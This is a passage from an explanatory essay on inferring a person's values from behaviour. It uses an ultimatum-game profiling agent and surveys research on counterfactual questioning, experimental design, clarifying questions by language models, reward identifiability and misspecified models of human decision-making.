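The other remedy, "ambiguity reduction via counterfactuals", returns to rounds the player has already played. The profiling agent asks what the player would have demanded next if her opponent had accepted a proposal he refused, or refused one he accepted.

To choose which round to ask about, the program calculates, for each observed round, what the norm would have been if the reply had been the opposite. It then measures the distance from each of these imagined norms to the nearest norm already in the data. It asks about the round with the greatest distance, adds the answer to the data and searches again. It stops when one pair is left or when it has asked as many questions as there were observed rounds.

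In the example, the natural question is what the player would have demanded if the responder had accepted 659. Her answer would be 680. With her actual demand of 620 after the refusal, the program then has two demands under norms that are 150 apart. A *vw* of 0.59 would have led to 682 instead of 680, so only one pair is left. By asking this one question, the program avoids having to wait for a lenient opponent.

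For estimates based on ten observed rounds, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues report these results:

| | Observation only | With further rounds | With counterfactual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates with a single best pair | 57.4% | 86.7% | 83.5% |
| Average number of interactions | none | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| Gap between predicted and observed demands | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.098 |
| Standard deviation of the norm | 36.1 | 42.6 | 45.5 |
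| Standard deviation of estimated *di* | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| Standard deviation of estimated *vw* | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Asking counterfactual questions works nearly as well as observing further rounds and takes less than a quarter as many interactions. Averaged over different numbers of observed rounds, the questions raised the share of single best pairs by 16.5% per interaction, compared with 4.1% for further rounds. They also spread the norms more widely, which fits the explanation that ambiguity depends on how far the norm has moved.

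Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues write that further rounds led to a unique solution in 33.2% of the ambiguous cases, and that counterfactual questions did so in 27.2%. But 42.6% of the estimates were ambiguous after ten rounds, so resolving a third of those would raise the share of unique solutions from 57.4% to about 72%, not to the 86.7% in the table. The figures make more sense as percentage points, because the table shows gains of 29.3 and 26.1 points. On that reading, both methods resolve well over half of the ambiguous cases, which is more than the text states.

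Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also let the profiling agent set the norm directly instead of changing it through replies. When the agent could choose any norm from 0 to 1,000 and interact up to 20 times, 97% of the estimates had a single best pair. Players who ignore their own values may account for much of the rest, since no norm can reveal their *di*. The researchers consider norms between 500 and 1,000 more realistic. With the agent restricted to that range, the result was only slightly better than with further rounds, and only when the estimate started from at least six observed rounds. Setting a norm for a real player would mean changing what she believes others expect, for example by telling her what other people have done.

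### Can people answer such questions?

The simulated human agent answers every question by applying its formula, so its answers are as accurate as its real demands. A person asked about round 4 after round 10 would have to remember what she believed in round 4, leave out everything she has learned since and imagine a different reply. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be very hard. They think further rounds may suit people better because playing them relies only on a person's latest impression of the norm.

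Small mistakes in the answers would matter. If the player in the example said 700 instead of 680, the calculation would give her a *vw* of 0.47 instead of 0.60.

Economists ask a similar kind of question in the "strategy method", where a participant states beforehand what she will do after each move the other player might make, and the experimenter applies the answer that fits the actual move. In the "direct-response method", she sees the move and then decides. The strategy method yields far more data about rare events. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) illustrates this with a game played by 66 pairs. Only five first movers passed the decision on to their partners, so direct responses would have supplied five observations, while the strategy method supplied 66. A profiling agent has much the same problem with refusals, which are rare but informative.

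Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference in behaviour, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. The clearest difference was in punishment, as people seem to be less angry about an offence they only imagine. In one experiment, when a partner deceived participants and chose the option that hurt them, participants punished the partner 56% of the time after seeing it happen, but only 28% of the time when they decided in advance. In another, 42% punished a selfish move after it happened, and nobody chose to punish it when deciding in advance.

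This may be less of a problem for the profiling agent, which asks proposers about their demands, not responders about punishment. But a refusal can make a proposer angry or anxious, and she may underestimate how much she would then give way. The comparison in the survey closest to the ultimatum game used three simplified versions of it. It found no significant difference between the methods for proposers or responders, but it had few observations.

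A program that profiles individuals also needs more than agreement on average. In a market-entry game that Brandts and Charness describe, the two methods led to about the same number of entries, but individuals differed in whether they had a clear cutoff for entering. In another experiment, which recorded both the strategies participants submitted and their actual choices, three of 31 choices contradicted the submitted strategy. When the experimenters had recommended a strategy, eight of 30 choices contradicted the submitted one, mostly because people submitted the recommended rule and then acted more leniently. If the same happened in the ultimatum game, a player's answers to hypothetical questions would overstate how much weight the player gives the norm.

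More recent evidence is mildly encouraging. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports an online experiment with over 8,000 participants that included a small ultimatum game. Deciding in advance did not appear to change how often responders refused unfair offers, but it made them less likely to refuse fair ones, which the researchers interpret as fewer mistakes. However, Chen and Schonger (2023) warn in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II* that the bias could be severe, because the two methods are strategically equivalent only in terms of money payoffs. Value inference is supposed to describe players who care about fairness, and their payoffs are not only monetary.

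Answers under the strategy method can also affect what participants earn, unlike answers about a round that is already over. A profiling agent could give answers this effect, and avoid relying on memory, by asking the player before each reply arrives what she will demand next if the responder accepts and what she will demand if he refuses. She would then have to keep to her answer. In the example she would answer 680 and 620, and the program could calculate her *vw* at once. Nobody seems to have tried this with the 2020 model.

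### Choosing the most informative question

Both remedies use rules of thumb about the norm to choose questions, without accounting for which pairs are still possible. For example, if the remaining pairs all have a *vw* of 0 and differ only in *di*, no question about replies can separate them, but the counterfactual method would still continue until it reached its limit.

A more general approach, Bayesian experimental design, starts from the remaining uncertainty. The program gives each candidate a probability and measures its uncertainty by the entropy, which for *n* equally likely candidates is log₂ *n* bits. An answer is informative to the extent that it lowers the entropy. Since the program doesn't know the answer when it chooses the question, it averages over the possible answers, as *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) explains. The result is the expected information gain:

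expected gain = entropy now − average entropy after the answer

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces the measure back to Lindley in 1956.

If the four candidates from the worked example are equally likely after the demand of 659, the entropy is 2 bits. The program could ask for the next demand after a refusal, which would be 592, 620 or 659. Half the time the answer will be 620, which leaves two candidates and 1 bit of uncertainty, so this question gains 1.5 bits on average. The program should ask for the next demand after an acceptance instead, because that answer is different for each candidate and gives the full 2 bits.

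The same calculation can show that a question is useless. Suppose the responder has refused 659, the player has asked for 620, and only the pairs with a *vw* of 0.59 and 0.60 remain. If the profiling agent accepts the 620, the norm becomes 639.5 and both pairs predict a next demand of 634, so the agent learns nothing. If it refuses, the pairs predict 613 and 612, and it gains 1 bit of information. With a real person, whose demands might vary randomly by 10 or 20, the agent would learn practically nothing from this difference of 1. If the decision model includes such noise, the method will favour questions for which the remaining pairs' predictions are far apart.

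Choosing questions well can greatly reduce the number needed. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that when environments are chosen well, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size and of the precision required. Its algorithm repeatedly picks the environment that rules out the most reward functions. In a simple maze, it did much better than methods that learn from a single environment.

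What to ask also depends on how the program will use the answer. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a program that asks a human for demonstrations, and offers two criteria for choosing them. One favours demonstrations that reveal most about the reward. The other favours those that help the program act nearly as well as it could if the reward were known, and it comes with a guarantee that holds even when the demonstrator makes mistakes. The paper also shows that an earlier rule of thumb for choosing demonstrations can prevent learning completely. Under the second criterion, a program that only had to bargain for the player would ask questions that distinguish a *vw* of 0.3 from one of 1, rather than 0.59 from 0.60.

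### Questions asked by language models

In the ultimatum game the program can list all its candidates and calculate what each would answer. Most requests to a language model have no such list. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model in place of the decision model. It derives probabilities for the possible answers from the language model's predictions, and uses them to choose the question with the largest expected information gain, given the answers so far. This method did substantially better than simply prompting a model to ask good questions, both at Twenty Questions and at finding out users' preferences.

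The probabilities are the weak point, however. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* cautions that the answers a model rates as likely may not match what the person wants. For example, a language model that assumed everyone prefers an even split would have no reason to ask whether this person does.

Without such methods, language models tend to answer open-ended requests directly and fill the gaps with assumptions instead of asking, as *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) notes. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) tested them as interviewers who have to find out what a client needs from a piece of software. All the models mostly asked about new topics. They rarely asked the client to clarify something already said, and those questions were less effective. Having the models reason step by step improved their individual questions but didn't necessarily uncover more of the client's needs, partly because some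 models ended the interview sooner.

Training or prompting can produce more orderly interviews. The questioner in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) starts with broad questions, such as a film's genre and decade, then asks about directors and tone, and finally about details such as special effects. The baseline in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) is a simpler interviewer, instructed to ask one easy question per turn and then write a profile that rates each preference from 1 to 5 and cites what the user said as evidence. The preferences in both papers are mostly about films or the style of an answer. A rating for "simple language" is easier to obtain than a weight for fairness, because people know fairly well what they like to read.

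People need to be asked questions because they overestimate how completely they can describe their preferences unprompted. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), participants wrote instructions for a model and rated how well these covered what they wanted. After they saw test cases, their average rating fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for reading recommendations and from 5.4 to 4.8 for moral judgements.

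A program can also show the person its estimate and ask whether it is right. *From Weights to Words* (2026) translates a preference model's estimates into ordinary language that people can edit. In its experiments, 450 participants judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. The experiments describe each option on ten dimensions, which for the dilemmas include moral integrity and respect for tradition. Showing the player in the ultimatum game a sentence such as "You would ask for about 630 if you didn't care what others expect" might reveal a wrong estimate faster than playing several more rounds.

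But people may be poor at checking a program that has just questioned them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 participants make everyday decisions with a language model that either did or did not ask clarifying questions first. The questions made participants feel better understood and more satisfied, but also led them to spend less time reviewing the answers and to accept more of them unchanged, including answers that violated conditions the participants had explicitly set. They were especially likely to miss violations concerning the part of the decision the model had asked about. A program that asked a player about her wish for fairness and then misjudged it might therefore still get her approval.

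Conversation with a language model can change the values a program is trying to measure. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) used a version of Schwartz's questionnaire to measure people's value priorities before and immediately after they discussed a dilemma with a model, and again after they had advised on another dilemma without AI. According to its subtitle, the conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a personal focus. The participants were discussing how to advise someone rather than answering questions about themselves, so an interview could have a different effect. If the effect were similar, a profiling agent that questioned a player at length before she bargained might make her care more about her own gain.

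## What must be assumed about how the person decides

The profiling agent in the simulated games already had the decision model, but a program that observes a real person has to guess that person's model. The argument's third premise is that this guess can be close enough to recover the right weights. Most of the evidence comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where the unknown is a reward rather than a pair of weights. The difficulty of the inference depends on whether the program has the correct decision model, a slightly wrong one or no information about the model.

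### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Even the right decision model may not be enough to determine the reward. Ng and Russell acknowledged this in their 2000 paper for people who always act optimally. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good, so it fits any behaviour.

Suppose a player can demand 500, 600 or 700 and always demands 600. If she acts optimally, 600 brings her the highest reward. Her second choice might be 500 or 700, and she would behave the same way in either case. Her behaviour therefore doesn't show which of the two a program should demand when bargaining for her if 600 is not allowed.

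The program could learn more from a person who makes occasional mistakes. Most work on inferring rewards assumes that people are "noisily rational", or Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose better actions more often but not always. For a single choice, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how consistently the person picks the best option. A player with a β of 1 who prefers 600 to 500 by one unit of reward will choose 600 about 73% of the time. If she prefers it by two units, she will choose it about 88% of the time. The program can therefore infer how strong her preference is from how often she chooses 500, which it couldn't do if she always chose 600.

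Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons with this kind of noise are less ambiguous than comparisons without any. They caution that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. It also requires knowing β. If β is unknown, a careless person with strong preferences looks the same as a careful person with weak ones, because only the product of β and the reward affects a person's choices.

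### What unlimited data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues also asked which rewards a program could not tell apart even with unlimited observations of a noisily rational person in one environment. They proved that such rewards can differ in exactly two ways, alone or in combination.

A program that watches someone's choices can't detect a shift of reward between the possible outcomes of the same action if the action's average reward stays the same. Imagine two players who can demand either 500, which responders always accept, or 600, which they accept nine times out of ten. The first player cares only about money, so a demand of 600 is worth 540 to her on average. For the second player, getting 600 accepted is worth 650 and having it refused is worth −450, which also averages 540 (0.9 × 650 − 0.1 × 450). If both value the safe 500 at 500, they will choose 600 equally often, and the program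 can't tell them apart however long it watches.

The two players would behave differently from each other with other responders. If a new group accepts a demand for 600 only 85% of the time, the demand is worth 510 to the first player and 485 to the second. The first player still does best by asking for 600, but the second should now ask for 500.

The other kind of difference, "potential shaping", arises only in decisions with several steps. It changes the reward by

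γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns a number to every situation, *s* is the situation before a step, *s*′ is the situation after it, and γ is the discount factor, which says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose a woman with a discount factor of 0.9 walks to work through a park. One possible reward gives her points only for reaching work. Another also gives her 9 points for entering the park and takes away 10 when she leaves. The loss comes one step later, so it counts as 9 when she decides whether to enter, and the two cancel out. (If she lingers, the second reward costs her 1 point per step, which cancels out as well.) She would take the same route under both rewards.

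A program that adopted the second reward with a discount factor of 0.5 would count the loss on leaving as only 5 and wrongly calculate that passing through the park brings a net gain of 4. It might then send her there on a detour.

Neither kind of ambiguity matters if the program acts in the environment where it learned the reward and discounts later rewards as the person does, because all the rewards that fit then recommend the same behaviour. But a program infers a person's values in order to act for her in new situations, where this guarantee no longer holds. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the discount factor or the way actions lead to outcomes changes even slightly, the rewards that fit always include some that differ from each other as much as the paper's measure of difference allows. These are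 worst-case results and don't mean that a program will typically pick such a reward.

Programs can avoid much of this ambiguity by testing fewer candidate rewards. In the 2020 model, the utility of a demand depends only on how well it serves wealth and fairness, not on whether the responder accepts it, so the model cannot represent a player who hates refusals. The weights are easier to identify because the designers excluded such alternatives in advance, not because the player's behaviour ruled them out.

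### When the decision model is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a program that doesn't know how a person decides can't infer the person's values, however much behaviour it observes. Their argument has five steps.

1. A person's behaviour results from a reward, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions. The planner contains all her biases and mistakes.
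2. Observation can reveal at most her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the program knows the whole policy already.
3. Any reward can produce any policy if it is paired with a suitable planner. The proof is short, because one possible planner ignores the reward and produces that policy regardless.
4. The policy alone therefore places no limits on what the person wants. The program needs some assumption about the planner.
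5. A general preference for simple explanations can't serve as that assumption, because absurd explanations are among the simplest.

If a responder accepts an offer of 400 and refuses an offer of 100, at least three combinations of planner and reward explain both decisions.

| Planner | Accept 400 | Refuse 400 | Accept 100 | Refuse 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
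| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Accepts 400 and refuses 100 whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row she is rational and gets what she wants. In the second she wants the opposite and fails every time. In the third she doesn't care about the outcome and acts from habit. A program meant to serve her should copy her in the first case and do the reverse in the second, while in the third it could do anything.

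Observing the person in more environments can reduce the ambiguity between rewards under a known decision model, but it doesn't help here, because the program is already given what she would do in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the program does, there is some reward for which its loss is at least half of the largest loss possible. The program can't rule that reward out, since every reward fits the person's behaviour.

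### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When data fit many theories, scientists usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the responder would ever do is a million characters long. Any planner and reward that fit her behaviour also reproduce it once a short instruction applies the planner to the reward, so together they cannot be much shorter than a million characters.

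Each of the three pairs in the table consists of a description of her behaviour plus a line or two of code, such as "do this whatever the reward is" or "give one point for doing this and choose the action with the most points". The pairs are hardly any longer than the description itself, so they are close to the simplest explanations there can be.

A more sensible explanation might be that she likes money and fair treatment but sometimes refuses an offer in anger and regrets it. This explanation has to specify which refusals are mistakes. If her behaviour doesn't contain that information, adding it makes the explanation longer, and a program that prefers short explanations will choose an absurd one instead.

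Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but call it a conjecture. A complete account of someone's biases would need a lot of numerical detail, for example to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in one study changed their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle after hearing an argument for the other side. Finally, thinkers have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour and have not found one.

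The observers were judging the same actions, so their disagreements are good evidence that behaviour doesn't settle which actions are mistakes. The disagreements are weaker evidence about how long the rule must be, because there could be a short one that nobody has found.

Part of the argument would hold even if the conjecture were false. We can take any sensible planner and reward, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The behaviour is the same and the explanation is only slightly longer. Simplicity might still favour the original, but that depends on the programming language. In a language with a short command for finding the smallest number and none for finding the largest, the reversed version could be shorter, even though nothing about the person has changed.

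Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the choice of language is a weakness of the whole approach. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character and all others are very long, but they would need to know the sensible explanation already. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not mixtures that apply one pair in some situations and another elsewhere.

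### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs normative assumptions about which parts of behaviour express what a person wants and which parts are error. They give the example of an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in which people whose social security numbers ended in higher digits were willing to pay more for goods. This behaviour is consistent with a desire to pay more when one's number ends in high digits, but most people would call it a mistake because they assume that nobody wants this. A program given the same assumption can treat the effect of the digits as error and estimate what people would have paid without it.

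The assumption about how people decide also affects what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. This conclusion is correct under the assumption that people always act on their wants. The system can recognise the manipulation only if it assumes that such advertisements can make people act against their wants.

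Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite this result and regard their decision model as a way to supply the normative assumptions. The model makes the extreme assumption that no part of a demand is an error. If a real player typed 650 when she meant 560, the profiling agent would search for weights that explain the 650.

### Replies to the impossibility argument

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people as much as to programs, yet people infer one another's wants all the time. If a man runs after a departing bus, bystanders agree that he wanted to catch it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. They suggest finding a minimal set of such assumptions and building it into the program.

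This seems to be the best reply, because it makes an impossible problem merely difficult. It works well for buses but less well for bargaining, where bystanders who watch a woman refuse an offer of 100 may disagree about whether she is defending a principle or losing her temper. Even where they agree, a program that adopts their judgement has to assume they are right.

A second reply is that the program could ask people for their reasons. Their answers would give it more evidence, but speaking is also behaviour, so the program has to assume that people usually know their reasons and report them honestly. This is another normative assumption, though a plausible one.

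Others point out that psychologists already know a lot about human biases. If a person is known to be short-sighted in a particular way, a program can discard every planner that isn't. According to Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, when the type of a person's irrationality is known, a program can sometimes infer her reward better than it could if she acted optimally. But calling something a bias requires first judging that it doesn't serve the person's goals. Research on biases therefore supplies normative assumptions that researchers have thought about carefully, rather than removing the need for them.

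A program could also look at how a decision came about. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, with a very strong hand. Her opponent Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. An observer who could read the procedure in her head might see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the observer knows what each part of the procedure stands for, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain in this way.

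All four replies add an assumption about the planner. They make the theorem matter less in practice but don't contradict it, because it rules out inferring what people want from behaviour alone.

### A decision model that is slightly wrong

In practice, programs assume a decision model that is roughly right. Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. Their strict standard requires the inferred reward to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order as the true reward, while their lenient standard only requires it to rank the same behaviour first.

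If the program assumes that people act optimally, any error in this assumption makes it fail even the lenient standard. If it assumes that they are noisily rational, it meets the strict standard only if its sole mistake is about β, which measures how consistently people choose the best option. It can make many more mistakes and still meet the lenient standard, as long as people take every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often.

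Suppose a player demands 500 in 20% of rounds, 600 in 50% and 700 in 30%. She likes 600 best and 500 second best, but when she makes a mistake, she usually demands too much. A program that assumes noisy rationality will correctly infer that 600 is her favourite. It will also wrongly infer that she prefers 700 to 500, so if 600 is not available, it will demand 700 for her.

Wrong assumptions about the future are more harmful. None of the standard models meets even the lenient standard if the program's discount factor is wrong, or if its assumptions about how actions lead to outcomes are wrong. For example, a woman negotiating over pay can take 500 now or get 800 by holding out for two more steps, and she takes the 500. If her discount factor is 0.7, the 800 is worth only 392 to her (0.7 × 0.7 × 800), so her choice makes sense even if she cares only about money. A program that assumes a discount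 factor of 0.9 will value the 800 at 648. It may then attribute her choice to some other value, such as harmony, worth at least 148 to her, when the real cause was impatience.

Real people also don't seem to use a constant discount factor. Many studies suggest that they discount hyperbolically, so a delay matters most when the earlier reward is close. One version divides an amount by 1 + 0.5 × delay in days. Someone who decides this way would rather have 600 in eleven days than 500 in ten days (discounted values of 92 and 83). After ten days, she prefers 500 now to 600 tomorrow (500 and 400). She may therefore plan to wait for the larger amount but take the smaller one every time.

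If a program treats a person's mistakes as random when they always go in the same direction, it will infer the wrong preferences. Random mistakes average out over many observations, but these don't, so further observations only lead the program to assign a higher probability to the wrong conclusion. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman showed in 2015 and 2016 that assuming noisy rationality can fail for this reason. They built hyperbolic discounting and short-sighted planning into the decision model and inferred the person's biases together with her preferences. This helps only with the biases that the designers included.

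### Do small errors stay small?

Skalse and Abate's two standards are all-or-nothing, so they don't distinguish a program that fails by a little from one that fails by a lot. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how the size of the error in the decision model affects the size of the error in the inferred reward. They measure the error in the decision model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the assumed and true models give every action the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart.

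Hong and colleagues first prove a negative result for actions that can take any value on a continuous scale. For any set of observations, there is a person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model in every situation, but whose reward the program infers with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only at the exact actions the program observed. For example, such a person might be very likely to demand exactly 612.37 while avoiding 612.36 and 612.38. They consider this unlikely in practice.

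The favourable result requires an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that if a higher reward for chocolate has made a person prefer it to vanilla, raising that reward further never makes her switch back. The average squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/*c* times the average divergence between the assumed decision model and the person's true one, where *c* measures how sharply the observations distinguish between different rewards. If designers improve the decision model, this limit shrinks in proportion to the divergence.

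The limit can be very generous, however. For a person with the wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 × |A| × R × |difference between the discount factors| / ((1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor))

where |A| is the number of possible actions and R is the largest possible reward. With five actions, a largest reward of 1, and factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 50. A divergence of 1 already means that a typical action is almost three times as likely under one model as under the other, so a guarantee that it won't exceed 50 is of little use.

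These results seem to contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that any error in the discount factor can spoil the inference, but the two papers make different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the observations would single out one reward if the decision model were right, and they measure how far the estimate is from that reward on average. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward and require a guarantee that holds for all of them. A program that estimates a few weights for values known in advance is closer to the setting of Hong and colleagues, so small errors in its decision model may well do limited damage.

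The 2020 model doesn't fully meet their conditions, though. Observations can't distinguish between settings of *di* below about −0.12, so *c* would be 0 in that range and the theorem would give no limit on the error.

### Experiments with wrong models

Hong and colleagues tested their theory in three small grid worlds. The simulated person could walk to a distant goal past dangerous lava, or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1 point. The program had to infer how much more the goal was worth. The person could move in four directions or stay put, and 30% of the time she went in a direction she hadn't intended. In some runs she underestimated this risk, which made her too eager to reach the goal, and in others she was short-sighted, which made her too fond of the waypoint. The program assumed she was noisily rational, without these biases. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally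 with the difference between the assumed and the true behaviour, and small differences led to small errors.

They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's position from how the craft moved. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game.

Ten people then played a simplified version. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a model to imitate the players and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then gradually shifted the program's assumption from near-perfect play towards this model. The estimate of the pad's position improved as they did so, and there was no sign that a small error in the decision model could cause a huge error in the estimate.

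This is encouraging, but only an easy test of value inference. The unknown was a single number, and the researchers knew the right answer because they had placed the pad themselves. They also pooled the ten players' data, while a profiling agent works with one person. Their decision model improved by moving directly towards the truth, whereas designers who correct one bias at a time might do worse for a while if two of their errors had been cancelling out.

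*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested how well a program could infer rewards from the behaviour of simulated people with various biases, using randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. In one condition the program used a correct model of the person's bias, and in the other it always modelled the person as noisily rational. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality made the inferences far worse than the biases themselves did.

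In one of their examples, a short-sighted person in a grid world walks to a reward at the bottom because she can't see far enough ahead to notice the one at the top. A noisily rational person would go to the bottom only if the reward there was not much smaller than the one at the top. The program assumes she is noisily rational, so it infers that she values the bottom reward at least about as much as the top one, although she never compared the two.

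### Why the 2020 test could not reveal this error

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues could not have found an error of this kind, because their profiling agent used the same formula that produced the demands. The number of tied pairs measures the ambiguity that remains if the formula is right, and it can be low even when the formula is wrong.

A different player in the earlier example might be more cautious about what others expect. She places the norm a third of the way from the highest accepted demand to the lowest refused one, instead of halfway. As before, responders have accepted demands up to 550 and refused demands of 850 or more, and the player has a *vw* of 0.6 and a value demand of 631. Responders refuse her next two demands.

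| | Her own norm | Her demand | Norm assumed by the program | Demand predicted with a *vw* of 0.73 and a value demand of 616 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demand | 650 | 639 | 700 | 639 |
| After one refusal | 580 | 610 | 594.5 | 610 |
| After two refusals | 570 | 607 | 580 | 606 |

The program would estimate a *vw* of about 0.73 and a value demand of about 616. With these weights, its formula reproduces all three demands to within one unit, while with her true weights it would miss the first by 20. The program would therefore reject her true weights because its formula is wrong, and its almost perfect predictions would not reveal the error.

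Further refusals would not distinguish the two explanations. Placing the norm a third of the way up has the same effect on her demands as caring less about a norm placed halfway, combined with a slightly lower value demand, as long as the highest accepted demand stays at 550. An acceptance would change that. If a responder accepted 607, she would next ask for 622, but the program would expect 614. A real person's demands vary for many reasons, so a difference of 8 would be easy to overlook.

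The wrong weights would matter most with people who have very different expectations. If the player came to believe that others expected a demand of 900, she would ask for 739, but the program would ask for 693 on her behalf.

The formula probably differs from how people play, since the simulated agents raised their demands about four times as much over ten rounds as people did. A better test would generate demands with one decision model, estimate the weights with another, and compare the estimates with the true weights. This is possible with simulated players, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues did not try it.

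### Models trained on human choices

Designers could also let a program learn how people decide, instead of writing a formula for it. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn a person's biases from her behaviour in several similar tasks, then use those biases to infer her reward. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

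Much larger data sets are now available. Centaur, a 2025 model, was trained on a large collection of human choices from psychology experiments. Its critics dispute how well it captures the way people think, but even perfect predictions would leave a harder problem for value inference. In Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the program is given what the person would do in every case, and it still can't distinguish her reward from the opposite one.

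To infer a reward, a program needs to know how a person's behaviour would change if she wanted something else. Records of choices don't show this unless someone knows what the people wanted at the time. Experimenters can sometimes arrange to know this by giving people a goal. In the game Lunar Lander, they assume that players are trying to reach the landing pad, which is usually reasonable. They can then measure how the players fall short and use this to interpret other flights. No experimenter can set how much a person cares about fairness, so learning how that affects what she demands would require some other assumption.

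If a model predicted a player's demands much better than the formula did, the formula would be missing something systematic. But the formula could be wrong even if it predicted them as well as the model did. For example, the 2020 formula gets both weights wrong for the player who places the norm a third of the way up, yet no model could improve on its predictions by more than a single unit over those three demands.

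## Telling a value from a norm, a fear of rejection or a mistaken belief

A program can combine wealth, fairness and a norm correctly and still misjudge a player who acts for some other reason. The argument's first premise excludes this case by assuming that only the causes named in the model drive the behaviour. The obvious omission from the 2020 model is the fear of rejection. Its simulated proposers never consider how likely a responder is to reject their offer, though real proposers have good reason to.

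### A selfish proposer who demands 600

Suppose a man cares only about money and has the following beliefs about responders.

| Demand | Believed chance of acceptance | Money expected |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 98% | 490 |
| 600 | 90% | 540 |
| 700 | 60% | 420 |
| 800 | 30% | 240 |

He demands 600. A profiling agent that gives norms no weight will choose a *di* of about 0.36, which gives a value demand of 600. Wealth then has an importance of 1.18 and fairness 0.82, so the agent concludes that he cares about fairness 70% as much as money, when in fact he doesn't care about fairness at all. If the agent then bargained for him with someone who couldn't refuse, it would demand 600 and cost him 400.

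Letting the program consider norms as well doesn't help. It will find more combinations that fit, but all of them attribute the demand to his values, a norm or both.

His beliefs may also be wrong. If responders really accept a demand for 700 four times out of five, it would earn him 560 on average, more than he expects from 600. A program that rightly inferred that he only wanted money could correct his mistake, while one that inferred that he liked a 600–400 split would repeat it indefinitely.

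Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, point out that the ultimatum game mixes up a proposer's concern for fairness with his expectations about refusal. They write the choice of a strategic proposer as

X* = arg max u(M − X) F(X)

where M is the sum to divide, X is the offer, u is the utility of the money he keeps and F(X) is the probability he assigns to the responder accepting. The utility function contains no fairness, yet the best offer can be generous.

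One remedy is to ask proposers what they expect. Hoffman and colleagues did so with a questionnaire, handed out while the responders were deciding. But a program given a proposer's beliefs could still misinterpret his choice. Suppose he thinks responders will accept a demand for 600 with a probability of 98% and a demand for 700 with a probability of 88%. Demanding 700 would earn him 616 on average and demanding 600 only 588, so choosing 600 gives up 28 on average. He might choose 600 because he values fairness, but he might also do so because he dislikes risk. If his utility is the square root of the money he gets, demanding 600 has an expected utility of 24.0 and demanding 700 only 23.3.

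### Taking away the threat of refusal

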